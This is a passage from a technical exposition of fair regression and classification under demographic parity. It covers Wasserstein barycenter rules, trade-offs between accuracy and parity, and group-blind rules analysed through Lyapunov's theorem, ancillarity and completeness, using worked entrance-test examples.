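On the entrance test, such functions exist for every target distribution ν. Because the scores are continuous, each group's distribution function turns its scores into ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applying the quantile function of ν to these ranks gives outputs with distribution ν in both groups. In a finite sample, an exact match may be impossible, as with the 1,000 men and 1,001 women.

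The class also includes rules that nobody would want. Let the target be normal with mean 55 and standard deviation 7.5. The functions

f(x, 1) = 55 + 0.75(x − 60) and f(x, 2) = 55 + 1.5(x − 50)

both reach it, but so does 55 − 1.5(x − 50) in group 2, because the normal curve is symmetric. With this last function, the rule ranks group 1 correctly and group 2 backwards, so the best applicants in group 2 get the lowest scores. It adds 106.25 to the squared error, which is worse than the 87.5 from predicting 55 for everyone. A rule could also rank group 1 by test score and group 2 by date of birth, and still satisfy parity.

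### The most accurate rule

Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, and Chzhen and colleagues independently found the compliant rule with the smallest squared error. Their solution starts from the unconstrained best predictor η(x, s). Within group s, η has distribution νₛ, with distribution function Fₛ and quantile function Qₛ. The result requires each νₛ to have no atoms, meaning that no single predicted value has positive probability.

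Suppose first that the target ν is fixed. If two members of a group have predictions a < b and must receive outputs c < d in some order, the total squared change is smaller when a gets c and b gets d, because

(a − d)² + (b − c)² − (a − c)² − (b − d)² = 2(b − a)(d − c) > 0.

The best way to reach the target is therefore to keep everyone's rank within their group. The average squared change in group s is then W₂²(νₛ, ν), the squared Wasserstein distance between the group's predictions and the target.

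It remains to choose the target. Everyone at rank u will receive the same output q, whatever their group, so the average squared change at that rank is Σ pₛ(Qₛ(u) − q)². The weighted average q = Σ pₛQₛ(u) makes this as small as possible. Since it never decreases as u rises, these averages form a valid quantile function, and the most accurate rule is

f*(x, s) = Σ pₛ′ Qₛ′(Fₛ(η(x, s))), summing over all groups s′.

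The rule finds the person's rank within their own group, looks up the prediction at that rank in every group, and averages those predictions, weighted by each group's share of the population.

The resulting output distribution is the Wasserstein barycenter of the groups' distributions, the ν that minimizes Σ pₛW₂²(νₛ, ν). It averages the groups' values at each rank, so it differs from the mixture obtained by pooling everyone's original predictions. If η had atoms, people with identical predictions might need different outputs, which the rule would have to assign at random.

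### The rule on the entrance test

A person z standard deviations above their group's mean has a test score of 60 + 10z in group 1 or 50 + 5z in group 2. The groups are equally large, so a person at that position in either group receives the average of the two scores, 55 + 7.5z. The resulting distribution is normal with mean 55 and standard deviation 7.5 in both groups.

| Position in the group | Score in group 1 | Score in group 2 | New score for both |
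|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations below the mean | 30 | 35 | 32.5 |
| 2 below | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| At the mean | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| 1 above | 70 | 55 | 62.5 |
| 2 above | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| 4 above | 100 | 70 | 85 |

A score of 70 in group 1 becomes 62.5. In group 2, a 60 becomes 70, and a 70, which is rare, becomes 85. Below 40 the adjustment reverses, so the lowest-scoring 2.3% of group 2 lose points and the lowest-scoring 2.3% of group 1 gain them.

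The rule preserves the order of people within each group but can reverse the order of people in different groups. An applicant from group 2 with a 60 now ranks above one from group 1 with a 70, although the group 1 applicant's expected performance is ten points higher. The reversal may correct a mistake if the performance records understate what group 2 can do, but if the records are accurate, the college is choosing an applicant it expects to do worse.

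### What the rule costs in accuracy

For two groups, the added squared error is

p₁p₂W₂²(ν₁, ν₂).

On the entrance test, W₂² is 125, so demographic parity adds at least 125/4 = 31.25 to the mean squared error. Predicting 55 for everyone adds 87.5, so the best compliant rule keeps about 64% of the improvement that the test scores offer over a constant prediction.

Chzhen and colleagues estimated the rule on five data sets, using random forests (averages of many decision trees) as the unconstrained predictors. The sensitive attribute was race in the first three data sets and gender in the last two. The last column gives the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap in acceptance rates at any cut-off.

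| Data | Predicted outcome | Squared error, before and after | Largest rate gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US communities | Violent crime rate | 0.020, 0.033 | 0.45, 0.08 |
| US law students | Grade average | 0.046, 0.064 | 0.11, 0.02 |
| US youth survey | Grade average | 0.055, 0.070 | 0.55, 0.03 |
| Portuguese schools | Final grade | 3.59, 4.18 | 0.45, 0.02 |
| One university | First-semester grades | 1.31, 1.49 | 0.10, 0.01 |

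The error rose by between 14% and 65%. The largest relative increase, for the crime data, is about what the theory predicts. The two groups of communities were almost equal in size and had average crime rates of 0.35 and 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Equalizing the averages alone therefore adds at least 0.25 × 0.22² ≈ 0.012 to the error, and the measured increase was 0.013. The 39% increase for the law-school data is harder to explain, because the original gap was small. Some of it may come from errors in estimating the rule rather than from parity itself.

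### Who has to move

The formula moves each group's predictions towards those of the other groups, in proportion to the other groups' sizes. Chzhen and colleagues illustrate this with salaries. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of the workforce, and its members at a certain rank earn 40,000, while majority members at the same rank earn 50,000. Under the rule, they all earn 0.2 × 40,000 + 0.8 × 50,000 = 48,000, so each minority member gains 8,000 and each majority member loses 2,000.

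An employer with one person from each group would pay 6,000 more in total. But if the workforce has the same make-up as the population, it has four majority employees for each minority employee, and those five cost 240,000 in total both before and after. *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) proves the general result that the overall average prediction doesn't change when the weights in the formula are the group shares.

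They also consider other weights, which make errors in some groups count more than errors in others. Suppose group 2 makes up only 10% of the applicants who take the entrance test.

| Weights for groups 1 and 2 | A 70 in group 1 becomes | A 60 in group 2 becomes | Average prediction | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group shares: 0.9 and 0.1 | 68.5 | 78 | 59 | 11.25 |
| Equal: 0.5 and 0.5 | 62.5 | 70 | 55 | 31.25 |
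| Inverse shares: 0.1 and 0.9 | 56.5 | 62 | 51 | 91.25 |

All three rules satisfy parity. Weighting by group shares gives the smallest total error, but the average squared change is 101.25 in group 2 and only 1.25 in group 1. If the rule sets salaries, this brings the minority's pay close to the majority's, but if it matches students to suitable courses, almost all the mistakes affect the minority. Weighting by inverse shares changes the majority's predictions most and lowers the average prediction from 59 to 51, so an employer who used it to set salaries would cut the pay of most of its staff.

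### Ranks among people of equal ability

Ranking people within their whole group can still treat equally able people differently. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) studies the stronger requirement that predictions have the same distribution across groups at every level of an underlying ability. This rules out the backwards ranking of group 2, which would give its able members lower scores than equally able members of group 1.

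The most accurate rule has the same form as before, but it compares each student only with students of the same group and ability. It then averages the groups' predictions at that rank and ability level. In the example, ability is a student's talent, and the features are homework and class participation, which reflect bias and chance events as well as talent.

Generali Lince and colleagues assume that ability has the same distribution in every group and that one can infer a person's ability from their features and group. The first assumption guarantees that their rule also satisfies ordinary parity. But people often disagree about whether ability has the same distribution in every group, and if it does not, equal treatment at each ability level can produce unequal distributions overall.

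### Yes/no decisions

Suppose a lender wants to approve people who will repay (Y = 1) and reject everyone else. Without parity, the rule with the fewest errors approves anyone for whom η(x, s) is at least 1/2. Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023) prove in *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures* that under parity, the rule with the fewest errors approves anyone for whom f*(x, s) is at least 1/2. They assume that within each group η has a continuous distribution on an interval.

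Parity forces the lender to approve the same share of every group. Within each group, it should start with the people most likely to repay. At rank u, the next person in group s repays with probability Qₛ(u), so approving rather than rejecting that person raises the chance of a correct decision by 2Qₛ(u) − 1. The lender must move down every group's ranking at the same rate, so it should continue as long as the weighted average of these gains is positive. This holds when Σ pₛQₛ(u) > 1/2, where the left-hand side is the value of f* at rank u.

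The rule applies a different cut-off to η for each group. In an example from Gaucher and colleagues, the unconstrained rule accepts 70% of one group and 24% of the other. The best rule under parity accepts 47% of each, with cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.2. It rejects a member of the first group with a 75% chance of a positive outcome and accepts a member of the second with a 25% chance. The average of the cut-offs, weighted by group shares, is always 1/2, so a small group's cut-off moves further from 1/2 than a large group's. American employers may not use different cut-offs on employment tests on the basis of race or sex.

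Gaucher and colleagues also derive the exact increase in the error rate:

E|η − 1/2| − E|f* − 1/2|.

Averaging across groups tends to pull predictions towards 1/2, where decisions are less reliable. The resulting increase in classification error is at most E|η − f*|, the average absolute change in the predictions. This average is at most the square root of the added squared error in the regression problem.

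For example, suppose two groups are the same size, with repayment probabilities spread evenly from 0.4 to 1 in group 1 and from 0 to 0.6 in group 2. The unconstrained lender approves five-sixths of group 1 and one-sixth of group 2, and makes the wrong decision for 28.3% of applicants. Under parity, it approves the top half of each group, with cut-offs of 0.7 and 0.3, and makes the wrong decision for 35%, an increase of 6.7 percentage points. Both upper bounds give 20 points because they include every change in a prediction, even those that don't change the decision.

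This result also means that the difference between parity in decisions and parity in scores disappears at the optimum. A lender that requires only equal approval rates loses nothing by using a score that satisfies parity at every cut-off. Gaucher and colleagues extend the result to other measures of performance, where f* stays the same and only the cut-off changes. One is the F₁-score,

2P(approved and Y = 1) / [P(Y = 1) + P(approved)],

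which gives no credit for correct rejections. In the lending example, the cut-off on f* that maximizes it is about 0.345, and the lender approves 76% of each group.

### Other measures of error

Squared error penalizes large mistakes heavily, which is not always appropriate. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* extends the argument to a broad class of error measures. If the outcome depends on the features and group only through a single number, such as an average or a probability, and the cost of errors satisfies a condition that makes rank matching optimal, the best compliant rule always has the form

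f(x, s) = Q(Fₛ(η(x, s))),

where η now stands for that number. Every rule of this form satisfies parity, because the ranks have the same distribution in each group. The error measure affects only the common quantile function Q, which one can find separately at each rank.

For squared error and for cross-entropy, a standard measure of error for predicted probabilities, Q is the weighted average derived above. For absolute error, Q(u) is the median of a mixture of the groups' outcome distributions at rank u and generally has no explicit formula.

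The choice between absolute and squared error can greatly affect whose predictions change. Suppose outcomes are almost perfectly predictable and group 1 makes up 60% of the population. The median at each rank is then close to group 1's value, so the rule that minimizes absolute error leaves group 1's predictions almost unchanged and gives members of group 2 the predictions of group 1 members at the same rank. Under squared error, group 1's predictions would move 40% of the way towards group 2's.

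### Moving part of the way

A designer who finds that full parity reduces accuracy too much can move the predictions only part of the way to the barycenter. *Obtaining Fairness using Optimal Transport Theory* (Gordaliza, Del Barrio and colleagues, 2019) proposed a randomized "repair" of data that gives up some fairness to lose less information. Chzhen and Schreuder later found the most accurate compromise for predictions.

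They measure a rule's unfairness by

U(f) = min Σ pₛW₂²(νf,ₛ, ν), taking the minimum over all distributions ν,

where νf,ₛ is the distribution of f's output in group s. For the unconstrained predictor, U(η) equals the squared error that full parity adds. They then require U(f) ≤ αU(η) for some α between 0 and 1. The most accurate rule that meets this limit is

f_α(x, s) = √α · η(x, s) + (1 − √α) · f*(x, s),

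and it adds (1 − √α)²U(η) to the squared error.

The proof is essentially the triangle inequality. Let D = √U(η) be the root-mean-square distance from the original distributions to their barycenter. A rule that meets the limit has distributions no more than √α · D from a common distribution, so it must have moved the predictions by at least (1 − √α)D. Moving everyone's prediction straight towards the barycenter achieves this minimum.

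With α = 1/2, the added error is only about 8.6% of the cost of full parity. On the entrance test, the compromises look like this:

| α | A 70 in group 1 becomes | A 60 in group 2 becomes | W₂ between groups | Added squared error | Share above 65, groups 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no constraint) | 70 | 60 | 11.2 | 0 | 30.9% and 0.13% |
| 1/2 | 67.8 | 62.9 | 7.9 | 2.7 | 24.3% and 0.9% |
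| 1/4 | 66.25 | 65 | 5.6 | 7.8 | 19.6% and 2.3% |
| 0 (full parity) | 62.5 | 70 | 0 | 31.25 | 9.1% and 9.1% |

Halving the unfairness U loses little accuracy partly because U is a squared distance, so the gap between the groups in points falls by only 29%. Members of group 1 are still about 27 times as likely to score above 65. Halving the gap in points requires α = 1/4 and loses a quarter as much accuracy as full parity does. The first steps towards parity therefore lose little accuracy, but they can leave a large disparity among the highest scorers.

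Chzhen and Schreuder also show that no rule can improve on these compromises in both squared error and U. A designer can therefore consider only these compromises, but still has to choose α.

### How different tolerances treat individuals

Wang and colleagues set an absolute limit on the distance between groups, such as five points, rather than limiting it to a fraction of the original unfairness. For two groups and squared error, their solution keeps the weighted average of the two groups' predictions at each rank and changes only the gap between them. How the gap changes depends on which Wasserstein distance is used.

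With a limit on W₂, it multiplies every gap by the same factor, which gives the same family of compromises as before. With a limit on W₁, it subtracts a fixed amount from every gap and sets gaps smaller than that amount to zero. With a limit on W∞, it leaves gaps within the limit unchanged and reduces larger ones to the limit. A five-point limit has the following effects on the entrance test.

| Distance limited to 5 points | Original gap of 5 | Original gap of 10 | Original gap of 20 | Added squared error |
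|---|---|---|---|---|
| W₁ | 0 | 4.5 | 14.5 | 6.8 |
| W₂ | 2.2 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 9.5 |
| W∞ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 12.0 |

The gap of 20 is between a score of 80 in group 1 and a score of 60 in group 2, so it concerns people near the top of their groups. If the scores decide who gets one of a few places, the W₁ limit leaves most of the disparity among the top scorers in place. That is also why it reduces accuracy the least of the three limits.

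Generali Lince and colleagues compare penalties instead of fixed limits in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*. The designer adds λ times a measure of unfairness to the squared error and minimizes the sum. A penalty on the squared W₂ distance again moves everyone's prediction part of the way towards the barycenter. Total variation distance depends on whether outputs coincide, not on how far apart they are, so bringing two people's predictions closer together doesn't reduce a penalty on it unless they become equal.

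The group-aware solution therefore pairs people across the groups and either gives both members of a pair the same prediction or leaves both unchanged. It equalizes predictions h₁ and h₂ when the added error, p₁p₂(h₁ − h₂)², is less than λ. For example, with equally large groups and λ = 9, a pair with predictions of 52 and 48 would both get 50, but a pair with 75 and 60 would keep their original predictions.

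Generali Lince and colleagues call the Wasserstein approach "egalitarian", because everyone shares in the adjustment, and the total variation approach "sufficientarian", because it secures equality for as many people as it can. The second label is questionable. Sufficientarians usually care whether people have enough, but the total variation penalty does not depend on how high or low anyone's prediction is. It also leaves the largest differences untouched, and the people affected by them may have the strongest complaint. In their experiments on law-school and crime data, models with the Wasserstein penalty achieved better trade-offs between accuracy and parity, even with parity measured by total variation.

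## Rules that may not use the group label: which ones satisfy parity

A group-blind rule applies the same function to everybody, so its designer cannot adjust each group's outputs separately. The functions that satisfy parity depend on how the groups' features differ. Every function satisfies parity in some populations, while only constant functions do in others.

### Easy cases

A constant function satisfies parity in every population. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, every function of the features satisfies parity, including the unconstrained best predictor η.

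More often, only some of the features have the same distribution in both groups. If a college knows each applicant's test score and month of birth, and the month is independent of the group, any rule that uses only the month satisfies parity. A designer can also combine features that differ between the groups into one that does not. Suppose applicants take a maths paper and a language paper. Group 1 scores ten points higher on average on both, but the two marks otherwise vary in the same way in each group. The difference between a person's two marks then has the same distribution in both groups. The college could use this difference to suggest a course, but not to judge overall ability.

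The features a rule uses must be jointly independent of the group, not just independent one at a time. In the earlier example with two examiners, each examiner's opinion is independent of the group, but the two opinions together reveal the group.

The last easy case is when the features reveal the group exactly, for example because the two groups attended different schools. A group-blind rule can then do anything a group-aware rule can, as in the case Lipton and colleagues consider. Conversely, Divol and Gaucher point out that a group-aware rule is a group-blind rule that takes the enlarged feature list Z = (X, S) as its input. A theory of group-blind rules therefore covers both settings.

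### A test for two groups

Chzhen and Schreuder call the two extreme cases, identical features and fully revealing features, clearly unrealistic. Their general test also covers everything in between. It starts from the difference μ₁ − μ₂, which is positive where feature values are more common in group 1 and negative where they are more common in group 2. Let μ₊ be the positive part and μ₋ the size of the negative part, so that

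μ₁ − μ₂ = μ₊ − μ₋.

A group-blind rule f satisfies parity exactly when

f♯μ₊ = f♯μ₋.

The proof takes one line. The pushforward is linear, which means that f sends the difference of two distributions to the difference of their outputs, so

f♯μ₁ − f♯μ₂ = f♯(μ₁ − μ₂) = f♯μ₊ − f♯μ₋.

The left side is zero exactly when the right side is. With finitely many feature values, this is the condition from the four-score example, where the differences had to add up to zero for each output.

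The two groups' feature distributions have a share 1 − m in common, where m is the total variation distance between them. Each person in this share has a counterpart in the other group with the same features, and a group-blind rule has to treat the two alike. Parity therefore restricts only how the rule treats each group's surplus, the remaining share m of people who have no such counterpart.

On the entrance test, m is 0.547. Group 1's scores are more spread out, so its surplus lies at both ends of the scale, with 0.6% of the group below 37.1 and 54.1% above 56.2. Group 2's surplus lies between those two scores. A cut-off of 40 gives equal acceptance rates because the surplus it rejects is 0.6% of each group and the surplus it accepts is 54.1%.

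μ₊ covers the feature values for which P(S = 1 | X = x) is greater than the group share p₁. Chzhen and Schreuder describe it as covering people who are more likely to belong to group 1, which is exact only when the groups are equally large. If group 1 makes up 90% of the population, a person with an 80% chance of belonging to it falls under μ₋.

The test makes the group-blind problem resemble a group-aware one, with the surpluses μ₊ and μ₋ in place of the two groups. Divol and Gaucher divide the feature values into a set where group 1 is more common, a set where group 2 is more common, and a set where the two are equally common. A person's features determine which set they fall in, so f can use unrelated formulas on the first two sets, as long as μ₊ and μ₋ end up with the same output distribution. On the third set, f can be any function.

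This simplification works only for two groups. With three, each pair of groups has its own split, and a feature value can fall in the positive part for one pair and the negative part for another.

### A family of compliant rules

Chzhen and Schreuder use the test to build a large family of rules that satisfy parity. The construction has four steps:

1. Compute the unconstrained best predictor η(x).
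2. Rescale μ₊ and μ₋ so that each has total mass 1, and find the distribution functions F₊ and F₋ of η under them.
3. Choose a function Q that takes a rank between 0 and 1, returns an output and never decreases.
4. Set f_Q(x) = Q(F₊(η(x))) where group 1 is more common, f_Q(x) = Q(F₋(η(x))) where group 2 is more common, and f_Q(x) = η(x) where they are equally common.

The rule f_Q ranks each person within the surplus containing their features and gives the same output to people with the same rank. The assumptions are that η has no atoms under μ₊ or μ₋ and that its second moments are finite. The first assumption ensures that the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both surpluses. Applying Q to the ranks therefore gives the same output distribution in both, so f_Q satisfies demographic parity.

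The assumption is about η, and it can fail even when the features are continuous. For example, if the average outcome depends only on whether an applicant has a degree, η takes just two values. The designer could then rank people by some other function of their features, since the argument works for any evenly spread ranks, whether or not they are based on η. Chzhen and Schreuder require Q to be continuous, but the argument also works without that condition. A Q that jumps from 0 to 1 gives a yes/no rule, such as the cut-off of 40 on the entrance test, where the jump is at a rank of 0.011.

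### Equal errors in the two groups

One member of the family has a further property. It uses

Q*(u) = ½ (F₊⁻¹(u) + F₋⁻¹(u)),

where F₊⁻¹ and F₋⁻¹ are the quantile functions. The rule finds the predictions at the same rank in the two surpluses and gives both people the midpoint. Chzhen and Schreuder prove that its average squared distance from η is then the same in both groups.

To see why, subtract the average for group 2 from the average for group 1. The common part of the two groups cancels, which leaves

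∫ (η − f)² dμ₊ − ∫ (η − f)² dμ₋.

At each rank, the rule moves the two predictions by the same amount, half the gap between them, so the two integrals are equal.

On the entrance test, where η(x) = x, the rule gives these predictions:

| Test score | Score at the same rank in the other surplus | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 60.9 | 53.0 |
| 50 | 68.4 | 59.2 |
| 56 | 95.6 | 75.8 |
| 57 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
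| 60 | 44.1 | 52.1 |
| 70 | 50.7 | 60.4 |
| 80 | 54.2 | 67.1 |

Raising the test score from 56 to 57 lowers the prediction by 27 points. A score of 56 is near the top of group 2's surplus, and 57 is near the bottom of group 1's.

The rule's average squared distance from η is about 98 in both groups. Predicting 55 for everyone gives 125 in group 1 and 50 in group 2, or 87.5 overall. So in this population the rule equalises the errors but is less accurate than a constant prediction. Other choices of Q are more accurate, and a constant Q gives the constant prediction.

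The equality also applies to the distance from η rather than from the actual outcome Y, so the rule will still make larger errors in group 2 if the test predicts performance less reliably there. Chzhen and Schreuder offer the rule as proof that non-constant rules with these properties exist, and argue against using it in practice. They leave open whether any group-blind rule that satisfies parity is more accurate than those in their family.

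### How large the class is

With continuous features, there are compliant yes/no rules for every acceptance rate, however many groups there are. This follows from Lyapunov's convexity theorem. Suppose there are k groups and none of their feature distributions has an atom, such as a score that 5% of a group shares. For any set A of feature values, the rule that accepts exactly the people in A has the acceptance rates

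(μ₁(A), …, μₖ(A)).

By the theorem, the lists of rates obtained from all possible sets A form a convex set. Accepting nobody gives (0, …, 0) and accepting everybody gives (1, …, 1), so the set also contains (α, …, α) for every α between 0 and 1. Therefore, for each such α, some deterministic group-blind rule accepts exactly a share α of each group.

The theorem does not guarantee that the rule is sensible. On the entrance test, accepting everyone who scores between 54.87 and 57.57 accepts 10% of each group but rejects all the best applicants.

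Fine detail in the features can replace a lottery, which lets a rule satisfy parity without using the group label. If a score has many decimal places, a rule that accepts people whose fourth decimal is even accepts nearly half of each group. Lyapunov's theorem guarantees that accepting some set of feature values makes the groups' acceptance rates exactly equal.

*Extension of Lyapunov's Convexity Theorem to Subranges* (2011) describes a stronger result by Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz. If the features have no atoms and there are finitely many possible outputs, then for any randomised rule and any finite list of averages, some deterministic rule gives the same averages. The list can include each group's acceptance rate and the overall error rate. Lotteries therefore cannot improve the accuracy of a yes/no rule under parity unless the features have atoms. The features had an atom in the earlier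 example where a lottery reduced the error rate from 50% to 37.5%, because everyone in group 1 had the same recorded features.

Parity is no harder to satisfy with scores than with yes/no decisions. Lyapunov's theorem gives a set that contains half of every group. Applying it again within that set and within its complement gives four sets that each contain a quarter of every group. If the halving continues forever, the sequence of halves each person falls into defines a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers are uniformly distributed in every group. Applying the quantile function of any chosen distribution to these numbers produces scores with that distribution in every group.

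Shen, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Compatibility for Change of Measures*, study a more general problem that comes partly from finance, which is when a single function can have a prescribed distribution in each of several populations. Roughly, the populations must differ at least as much as the prescribed distributions do. If the populations are identical, the distributions must be too, and if the populations do not overlap, any distributions are possible. Parity requires identical output distributions, which is the least demanding case.

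Their criterion also gives a test for parity that works for any number of groups. Applied to identical distributions, it becomes

E[P(S = s | X) | f(X)] = pₛ for every group s.

Parity requires that, among the people who receive a given output, the average probability of belonging to group s, judged from the features, equal that group's share of the population. In the table above, applicants with scores of 70 and 50.7 both get a prediction of 60.4. An applicant with a score of 70 is almost certain to belong to group 1, while one with a score of 50.7 has a 25% chance. The average probability over everyone who gets that prediction is one half.

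Atoms limit these results. Shen and colleagues note that if one group's feature distribution has an atom, no function can give every group the same continuous output distribution, because everyone in the atom receives the same output. Recorded data always have atoms, since test marks have a limited number of decimals and any sample contains finitely many people. The earlier example of 1,000 men and 1,001 women shows how severe the limits can be.

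### Ancillary statistics and similar regions

Statisticians call a function of the data ancillary if its distribution does not depend on the model's parameters. If the group s is the parameter and X is the data, a group-blind rule satisfies demographic parity exactly when it is ancillary. Statisticians studied ancillary functions long before anyone applied them to fairness, and *Ancillary Statistics* (Ghosh, Reid and Fraser, 2010) counts the concept among R. A. Fisher's fundamental contributions to statistical inference.

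Demographic parity and ancillarity have different purposes. Parity aims for predictions that contain no information about the group. An ancillary statistic contains no information about the parameter by itself, but as Lehmann and Scholz explain in *Ancillarity*, Fisher valued it because it can show how informative the rest of the data are. In their example, a coin toss decides which of two workers performs an experiment. The toss reveals nothing about the quantity being measured, but it greatly affects how informative the measurement is if one worker is much more careful than the other.

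When a yes/no rule satisfies acceptance-rate parity, the set of people it accepts has the same probability in every group. Statisticians call such a set a similar region. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted statistical tests that would wrongly reject a hypothesis equally often under every distribution the hypothesis allowed. Such a test rejects when the data fall in a set that has the same probability under all those distributions. They called this set a region "similar to the sample space" because, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Similarity region* explains, the whole sample space also has the same probability under each of them.

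This literature helps explain why it is hard to describe every compliant rule. A maximal ancillary is an ancillary that is not a function of any larger one, so it keeps as much detail as possible. Debabrata Basu showed that maximal ancillaries exist, subject to some technical qualifications, but that there can be more than one. Lehmann and Scholz add that no explicit method is available for constructing them.

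Each of the two examiners' opinions satisfies parity, but a rule that starts from either opinion and draws any further distinction between applicants violates it. Neither opinion is a function of the other, so there is no single most detailed compliant rule from which a designer could derive all the others. The designer has to choose between the two opinions using something outside the constraint, such as which one predicts the outcome better.

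The maths and language papers also have a classical counterpart, the first example in Lehmann and Scholz. The parameter there shifts every observation by the same amount, so the differences between observations are ancillary. Fisher introduced ancillarity with this example.

### When only constant rules comply

Lyapunov's theorem requires a finite number of groups. In the 1930s, Fisher posed a version of the problem with infinitely many. A village on the Nile wants to divide its land so that every resident's share has the same value however high the river floods, but the value of each field depends on the flood height. The possible heights correspond to the groups. If no indivisible piece of land has value, a solution always exists for finitely many heights, but may not exist for infinitely many.

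The same thing can happen with a continuous sensitive attribute, such as age. Suppose S can take any value in some interval, and the only feature, X, is normally distributed with mean s and variance 1 among people with S = s. Then only constant functions of X satisfy demographic parity.

The reason is a property called completeness, which Lehmann and Scheffe (1950) introduced in *Completeness, Similar Regions, and Unbiased Estimation*. A family of distributions is complete if the only function whose average is zero under every member is the zero function, ignoring sets of probability zero. Lehmann and Scheffe prove that the normal distributions with variance 1 are complete when the mean can be any real number, and the same argument works when the mean can be any value in an interval.

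The result about parity is an application of their theorem. Suppose f satisfies parity, and let A be any set of outputs. The probability that f(X) falls in A is then the same number c for every s. Let g(x) be 1 − c if f(x) is in A and −c otherwise. Its average is zero for every s, which means that

∫ g(x) e^(−(x − s)²/2) dx = 0.

Expanding the square and dividing by e^(−s²/2) gives

∫ g(x) e^(−x²/2) e^(sx) dx = 0 for every s in the interval.

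The left side is the two-sided Laplace transform of g(x)e^(−x²/2). A function whose transform is zero on an interval is zero almost everywhere, so g(x) = 0 for almost every x. But g takes only the values 1 − c and −c, so c must be 0 or 1. Every set of outputs therefore has probability 0 or 1, so f is constant.

The same restriction applies to randomised rules. Let a(x) be the probability that a person with feature x receives an output in A, and let g(x) = a(x) − c. The earlier argument then shows that a(x) = c for almost everyone. The output may still be random, but its probabilities are the same for almost everyone, whatever their features.

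This result depends on parity being exact. Suppose a rule accepts everyone whose score has a first decimal digit between 0 and 4, so 61.4 is accepted and 61.6 is rejected. Its acceptance rates at different values of s differ by less than four in a billion. If s takes only whole-number values, the rates are exactly equal, because shifting every score by a whole number leaves the decimals unchanged. The rule is useless, since the decimals carry almost no information about what a high score is supposed to measure. When completeness holds, exact parity excludes even rules like this one, but parity with a small tolerance allows them.

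When the attribute is continuous, rules that are not constant can sometimes satisfy parity. Lehmann and Scheffe show that the family of normal distributions with mean zero and varying variance is not complete, because all its members are symmetric. If scores are normally distributed and the attribute s affects only their spread around a common mean, a rule that accepts everyone above that mean accepts half the people at every value of s, and it could be useful.

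However, a deterministic rule that satisfies parity in this case must have an overall acceptance rate of 0, 1/2 or 1, even though no single score has positive probability. The squared score X² does have a complete family of distributions, so any compliant rule must accept the same share of people at almost every distance from the average. Each distance corresponds to only two scores, one above the average and one below, and a deterministic rule can accept both, one or neither. An admissions office that wants to accept 10% at every value of s would have to use a lottery.

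When a rule uses several features, Basu's theorem limits what it can use while satisfying parity. A statistic is sufficient if it captures everything the data reveal about the parameter. The theorem states that if a sufficient statistic is also boundedly complete, a slightly weaker condition than completeness, then every ancillary statistic is independent of it. Suppose applicants take several exam papers, and the marks of an applicant of rescaled age s are independent and normal with mean s and variance 1. The average mark is then sufficient and complete. A compliant rule can use the differences between an applicant's marks, but its output, being ancillary, must be independent of the average. If later performance depends only on the average and on chance, no compliant rule can predict it better than a constant.

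Lehmann and Scholz state the exact condition under which the only deterministic rules that satisfy parity are constant. This condition, weak completeness, requires that any set with the same probability under every distribution in the family has probability 0 or 1. It can hold with just two groups if the features have atoms, as in the changed four-score example. The family in that example is weakly complete but not boundedly complete, so a randomised rule could satisfy parity without treating everyone alike.

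## The most accurate group-blind rule and its effect on individuals

In 2024, Divol and Gaucher answered Chzhen and Schreuder's open question for two groups. Under a mild assumption, exactly one group-blind rule has the smallest squared error among those that satisfy parity, and it need not belong to the family that Chzhen and Schreuder described. Its prediction for a person depends only on η(x), the best prediction without parity, and Δ(x), which measures how strongly the person's features indicate membership in one of the groups.

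### How strongly features point to a group

The second number is

Δ(x) = P(S = 1 | X = x)/p₁ − P(S = 2 | X = x)/p₂.

Δ is positive for feature values that are more common in group 1, negative for those more common in group 2, and zero for those equally common in both. (Divol and Gaucher rescale it by a constant, which doesn't affect which rule is best.) If the groups are equally large, Δ ranges from −2 to 2, and features that give a 62.5% chance of belonging to group 1 have a Δ of 0.5. On the entrance test, a score of 70 has a Δ of almost 2, because nearly everyone with that score belongs to group 1. A score of 50 has a Δ of about −1.07.

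Δ also relates the population to the surpluses μ₊ and μ₋, the parts of the two groups that have no counterpart with the same features in the other group. If a share μ(x) of the population has features x, the difference between the two groups' shares with those features is Δ(x)μ(x). So |Δ(x)| is the surplus per person with features x, and 1/|Δ(x)| is the number of such people per unit of surplus.

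### The transport problem

A group-blind rule satisfies parity when μ₊ and μ₋ have the same output distribution. The error, however, counts everybody, because the rule must give the same output to all people with the same features. In terms of the surpluses, the added squared error is

∫ (η − f)²/|Δ| dμ₊ + ∫ (η − f)²/|Δ| dμ₋,

plus the error for people with Δ = 0. The best rule makes that last part zero by leaving those people's predictions at η. For everyone else, giving output y to features x has the cost

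c(x, y) = (η(x) − y)²/|Δ(x)|

per unit of surplus. The task is to move both surpluses onto one common output distribution at the lowest total cost. This is a barycenter problem, like the one for group-aware rules, but with a different cost.

The calculation is easy once we know who shares an output with whom. Suppose the rule pairs people who have η = h₁ and Δ = d₁ > 0 with people who have η = h₂ and Δ = d₂ < 0. The cheapest common output minimizes (h₁ − y)²/|d₁| + (h₂ − y)²/|d₂|, which gives

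y = (|d₂|h₁ + |d₁|h₂)/(|d₁| + |d₂|).

Suppose two people have original predictions of 70 and 50, and their values of |Δ| are 0.5 and 1.5, respectively. Both predictions become (1.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 50)/2 = 65. The prediction for the person with the less revealing features falls by 5 points, and the other rises by 15.

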